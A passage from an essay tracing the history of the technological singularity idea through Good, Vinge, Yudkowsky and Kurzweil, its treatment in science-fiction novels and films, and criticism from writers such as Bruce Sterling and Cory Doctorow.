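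There isn't even a remark of this kind for von Neumann, and there is no known evidence that he or Ulam took the idea of a singularity from fiction.

Scientists also influenced science fiction writers, but the evidence for this is uneven too. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* mentions that Norbert Wiener taught Campbell at MIT. Wiener later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, but his book on it came out 16 years after "The Last Evolution", and there is no evidence that he and Campbell discussed machines that improve themselves.

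The link between Good and *2001: A Space Odyssey* is much firmer. Good advised the director, Stanley Kubrick, on supercomputers for the 1968 film. In the accompanying novel, Arthur C. Clarke credited Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a breakthrough in the 1980s that let neural networks generate themselves and so made the computer HAL possible. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1959 and 1965, so his idea can't have come from the film. The film didn't spread the idea either, because HAL thinks faster than people but never designs a better machine.

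## How Vinge and later writers spread the idea

Vernor Vinge was still at school when he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", his first story about using a computer to raise intelligence. Hugo Book Club Blog's *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) dates the story to 1962, and the magazine *Analog* published it in 1966. The hero is a chimpanzee in a secret government laboratory. A computer has raised his intelligence to the human level, but all he really wants to do is read, according to Olson's *Singularity*, a review of Vinge's career.

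Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first person to get the same treatment. He once tried a similar story and sent it to John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" and by then edited *Analog*. *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's account of Campbell's reply, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

### The story nobody could write

A novelist can call a character a brilliant general, but when the general explains a plan, it can't be better than the best one the novelist can find.

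Yudkowsky lists three ways authors can cheat when writing characters smarter than themselves. They can plant useful objects in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles the character can solve, or decree that a plan which merely sounds good will work. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks suit a mind that is only faster than the author's, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, but they help much less with a mind that would think of something the author never could.

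Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them when they are children, disguised or senile. In "True Names" (1981), two hackers gain control of most of the world's computer networks and briefly think far beyond human level, then give up the power. Their enemy turns out to be an abandoned government program that has grown into a mind but runs too slowly to hold a conversation.

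Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first called the problem a singularity in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. His *Omni* column followed in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes the key passage, in which he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. When he reused the passage in a 1987 collection, he replaced the black hole with "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The new wording is less vivid but much closer to a testable claim.

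In Vinge's detective novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few hundred people skip fifty million years inside stasis fields, where no time passes, and come out to an empty Earth. Everyone else vanished in the twenty-third century. One character thinks aliens killed them, and others suspect that they became something greater and left, but the survivors can't tell from the ruins who is right. The commentators of 2026 have the same difficulty, and they also disagree about whether anything has happened.

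### A limit of the world or of storytelling?

The blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012) explicitly connects Campbell's rule about characters to Vinge's singularity, which concerns history. It argues that if people can't understand a superhuman mind, they can't understand a society that such minds build either.

A superhuman mind would not necessarily make the world unpredictable. If it spent its life in a locked room writing poems, no author could invent the poems, but the price of wheat would be as predictable as before. The world would become unpredictable only if such minds also controlled events and the results depended on thoughts that only they could have. Vinge supplied the first condition in 1993, when he wrote of superhuman intelligence driving progress. The second is much harder to establish, because people can often predict results without following the reasoning behind them.

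A novelist also needs more detail than a forecaster does. We can easily predict that a great physicist will publish a paper next year, but we can't write that paper ourselves. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computer engineers not to "buy a single grand projection" but to work out several credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. He admitted that this wouldn't cover every surprise, but the advice would be pointless if the engineers could predict nothing about the future.

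Some readers reject even the literary rule. James Wallace Harris calls it silly in *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), published on Classics of Science Fiction. He argues that people can't imagine being a dog, but they can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives. Writers, he says, could likewise describe a superhuman person by what that person perceives and does. Readers have no trouble following Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a man with a learning disability into a genius who masters languages and academic subjects, or Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, in which genetically engineered people don't need to sleep and so have more time to learn.

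These examples show that authors can describe minds at the top of the human range or slightly above it. They don't show that authors can describe a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's, the comparison Vinge used. He wrote that a bright person like Mark Twain could predict television (Twain did describe something like it in an 1898 story), but that a dog never could. Yet Vinge's definition requires only greater-than-human intelligence. A mind slightly above the best human one would meet it, and novelists could still describe that mind. Harris's examples therefore count against the definition as worded, but not against the idea behind it.

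Vinge thought science-fiction writers had felt the first concrete effects of the singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his NASA essay, Vinge (1993) describes them meeting "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now when they extrapolated, the future became unknowable much sooner. He had also heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

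The wall mainly stopped writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to known science. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge avoided this problem by changing the laws of physics. The galaxy is divided into zones, and the highest possible intelligence rises with distance from the centre, so ordinary people can have adventures in the middle zones while godlike minds stay at the edge. The novel shared the 1993 Hugo Award, one of the genre's main prizes, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. The writers' difficulty comes partly from the rules of their genre and partly from how hard the future is to predict, so it is weak evidence that forecasts of prices or elections will fail.

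### From a magazine column to the IMF

The Historical Dictionary's examples show the word reaching new audiences, though not how common it became. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", published in *Analog* in 1989, a character explains the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character credits "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people. This early popular explanation already leaves out the superhuman minds, and it is closer to what Clark told the IMF in 2026 than to what Vinge meant. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was joking about the singularity as an illness whose sufferers call genetic engineering obsolete.

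Vinge's 1993 essay spread partly through a small circle in California. Its magazine version appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, part of the group of publications that Stewart Brand had started. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the review, interviewed Vinge for *Wired* in 1995. In the interview, *Singular Visionary*, Vinge said that either the singularity would happen within fifty years or people would know by then in detail why it couldn't. This was a looser deadline than the 2030 in his essay. He also said, in a passage that Elon University reproduces, that his vision was "very narrow" compared with the apocalyptic ones then circulating. Brand gave the singularity a chapter in his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*, which the Long Now Foundation has put online in part. In that chapter, he credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events and cites his fiction.

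The idea also spread through the Extropians, technological optimists who discussed life extension and the copying of minds into computers on an email list. Yudkowsky (1998) told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had borrowed Vinge's 1987 collection from a library and reached the sentence about extrapolation breaking down on page 47. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In 2000 he cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He later told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. His own case fits this well, since the sentence that changed his plans comes from Vinge's commentary on "Bookworm, Run!", not from the story.

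Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* reached far more people in 2005. From 2006 to 2012 the institute held yearly Singularity Summits, where researchers, investors and writers met. Kurzweil was the main speaker at the first, and the novelist Cory Doctorow was on the programme. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, used the Summit to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of their first backers. After the last Summit, the institute sold the event to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had cofounded, and dropped "Singularity" from its own name.

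The meaning of the word changed as it spread. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter he had sent the year before to a programmers' magazine that had defined the singularity as rapid change and steeply rising graphs. He explained that the word first referred to mathematical infinities, then to black holes, then to a failure of understanding, and finally to infinities again. After Vinge named the event, others tried to calculate its date from trends in computing. Yudkowsky and others also speculated, half seriously, about the kind of speed explosion that Chalmers later described. People then began to apply the name to any graph that shot up to infinity, including graphs of world population. If he is right, the families of definition became confused partly because enthusiasts used the same exciting word for all of them.

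Clark read out two sentences of Vinge's essay to an audience of economists and central bankers in an October 2026 lecture, and credited the idea to "researchers and science fiction authors". He called the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon", using a black hole image that Altman had also used in 2025. That image has persisted more than Vinge's requirement of superhuman minds, which neither Clark nor Altman claims anyone has met.

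Broderick (2012), a science-fiction writer who had published a popular book on the subject in 1997, complains that von Neumann and Good often get credit that Vinge deserves. The complaint is fair about the name and the public debate, but Good described the intelligence explosion first, in work that Vinge told Blaschke he had "discovered". Vinge also thought that most people who came to the idea in the late twentieth century did so independently, so written acknowledgements probably record only part of how it spread.

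### What the novels did with it

In 2004 *Popular Science* asked whether science fiction was "about to go blind", according to *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), a MetaFilter discussion. Writers could still tell stories about the singularity without showing what they couldn't imagine. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes several ways they did this, such as ending the story before the takeoff or telling it through someone who has been left out.

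| Work | Where the singularity is | Whom the reader follows |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | In the past | People who missed it in stasis |
| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | At the edge of the galaxy | People and aliens nearer the centre |
| MacLeod, *The Cassini Division* (1998) | On Jupiter | The humans who guard against it |
| Stross, *Singularity Sky* (2003) | Before the story | Humans scattered among the stars |
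| Stross, *Accelerando* (2005) | During the story | A family that falls behind |
| Doctorow and Stross, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) | Before the story, in space | A man who stayed on Earth |

Ken MacLeod treated the singularity as a political problem. In *The Cassini Division*, people who copied their minds into computers have become superhuman and settled on Jupiter. They attack everyone else with computer viruses, so the socialist society of the inner planets relies on mechanical computers and debates whether to destroy the superhumans. One character calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven. In MacLeod's earlier novel *The Stone Canal* (1996), a character predicts that people will learn to control the singularity as they learned to control fire. MacLeod's characters use Vinge's term but dispute his claim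 that neither prevention nor confinement would work.

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* comes closest to showing the change as it happens. It follows three generations of one family while machine minds dismantle the inner planets to build shells of computers around the sun. The machines' economy becomes so strange that no one can take part in it and remain human, and the family has to move further out. The characters can't agree about the singularity either. One dismisses it as recycled religion, while another dates it to 1969, when two computers exchanged the first message on the network that became the internet. He reasons that nobody could have predicted what followed, but the printing press would probably meet that standard too.

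*The Rapture of the Nerds* is a satirical comedy about the problem of keeping up. Most of humanity has left to live as software in space, and its descendants bombard Earth with unsolicited designs for inventions. Juries of ordinary people have to decide which inventions are safe to allow, and the hero, a Welsh potter who hates technology, is called to serve on one. The jurors face a more dangerous version of the work that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts gave mathematicians.

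### Critics inside the genre

In June 2004 the novelist Bruce Sterling gave a talk in San Francisco called "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole". According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, his main complaint was about definitions. He said that the argument depends on "this magic term 'intelligence'", and that people who don't define their terms can easily divide by zero and get infinite speed. The criticism is a good one, because neither Good nor Vinge gave intelligence a unit.

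Sterling also found three earlier developments that resembled a singularity. The atomic bomb was sudden and seemed to open a new era, but people came to treat it as one more tool and one more problem. Computer viruses multiply exponentially. LSD felt world-changing to the people who took it. The LSD comparison is a joke, but it suggests that executives who report feeling a singularity happening are offering weak evidence of one.

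Some of Sterling's other objections were weaker. He called the idea dated because the world was still intelligible in 2004, but Vinge had said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005. Sterling made a better point when he said the present already looked like the glut of unabsorbed technical riches that Vinge expected in a world without superhuman minds.

Sterling expected that if a singularity did come, there would be several on different schedules, and that the people living through them would find most things banal. One listener on MetaFilter took his key point to be that the theory assumes many people and institutions will let it happen. That is a good objection to any forecast that only extends a curve, though the competition among AI companies since then suggests that many institutions would let it happen.

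Sterling liked the idea more as fiction. In a passage that a listener transcribed in ArtLung's *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, he called it a great place for a novel but said it makes little sense otherwise. He also praised Vinge, saying that in science fiction it is more important to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". But Vinge had presented his idea to NASA as a forecast, and a mistaken forecast needs correcting even if it inspires good novels.

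Other novelists worried that the idea resembled a religion. In a 2005 essay on Kurzweil that the Lifeboat Foundation republished, Doctorow couldn't decide whether it was a spiritual or a technological belief system, since it promises that people who live right may survive to see a transcendent moment. Vinge disliked the association. He told Blaschke that bringing the singularity into religion would only put religious claims "in new clothing", which they didn't need. The resemblance is a reason to check believers' arguments carefully, but it can't show that a claim about machines is false. In a 2011 blog post, Stross objected on more practical grounds that customers want machines that do as they're told, so companies have little reason to build one with desires of its own. This counts against many stories about AI, but Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is skilled at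 design.

### Killer robots

Films reached a much larger audience than any of these novels. Eden concluded in 2016 that film versions of the singularity are not scientific hypotheses and that critics often confuse the two. In *The Terminator*, a hostile superintelligence sends robots to hunt people down. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, which would not work because people need more energy in food than they give back. Eden complains that popular culture has made the singularity synonymous with such uprisings. Most serious writers on the dangers of AI reject that scenario. They worry that a machine indifferent to people could do great harm while pursuing some other goal.

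Journalists certainly confused film plots with serious work on the singularity. The Historical Dictionary quotes a 2011 *New Yorker* article that explained Kurzweil's singularity as "the 'Matrix' moment" when AI matches or overtakes humankind. Eden complains that critics attribute film plots to serious authors, and his examples are articles in the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica*. His complaint fits the strongest critics much less well. Walsh, Thorstad and Nordhaus raised objections about growth curves, diminishing returns and economic assumptions, which don't depend on films about robots.

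Eden accepts that some stories have improved people's understanding of AI and its risks, and he mentions *2001* and *Ex Machina* as subtler examples. Stories also gave forecasters something definite to discuss. In his 2005 talk on accelerating change, Vinge matched possible routes to the singularity with works of fiction, pairing an internet that comes to life with a story by Sterling. Films can also draw attention to serious arguments. When *Transcendence*, in which a dying scientist copies his mind into a computer, came out in 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists used it to open a newspaper article on the risks of AI.

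Fiction also made the singularity look like a single moment. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the machine Skynet becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. Vinge is partly responsible for this image, since he wrote of "a point" and of change "perhaps in the blink of an eye". But he later allowed for a soft takeoff lasting years, and Kurzweil's definition describes a period. Neither definition requires a first day, so the lack of one isn't evidence against them. Stripe, however, counts the days since 1 January 2026, and its figures for new businesses give no reason to start on that date rather than a week earlier or a month later.
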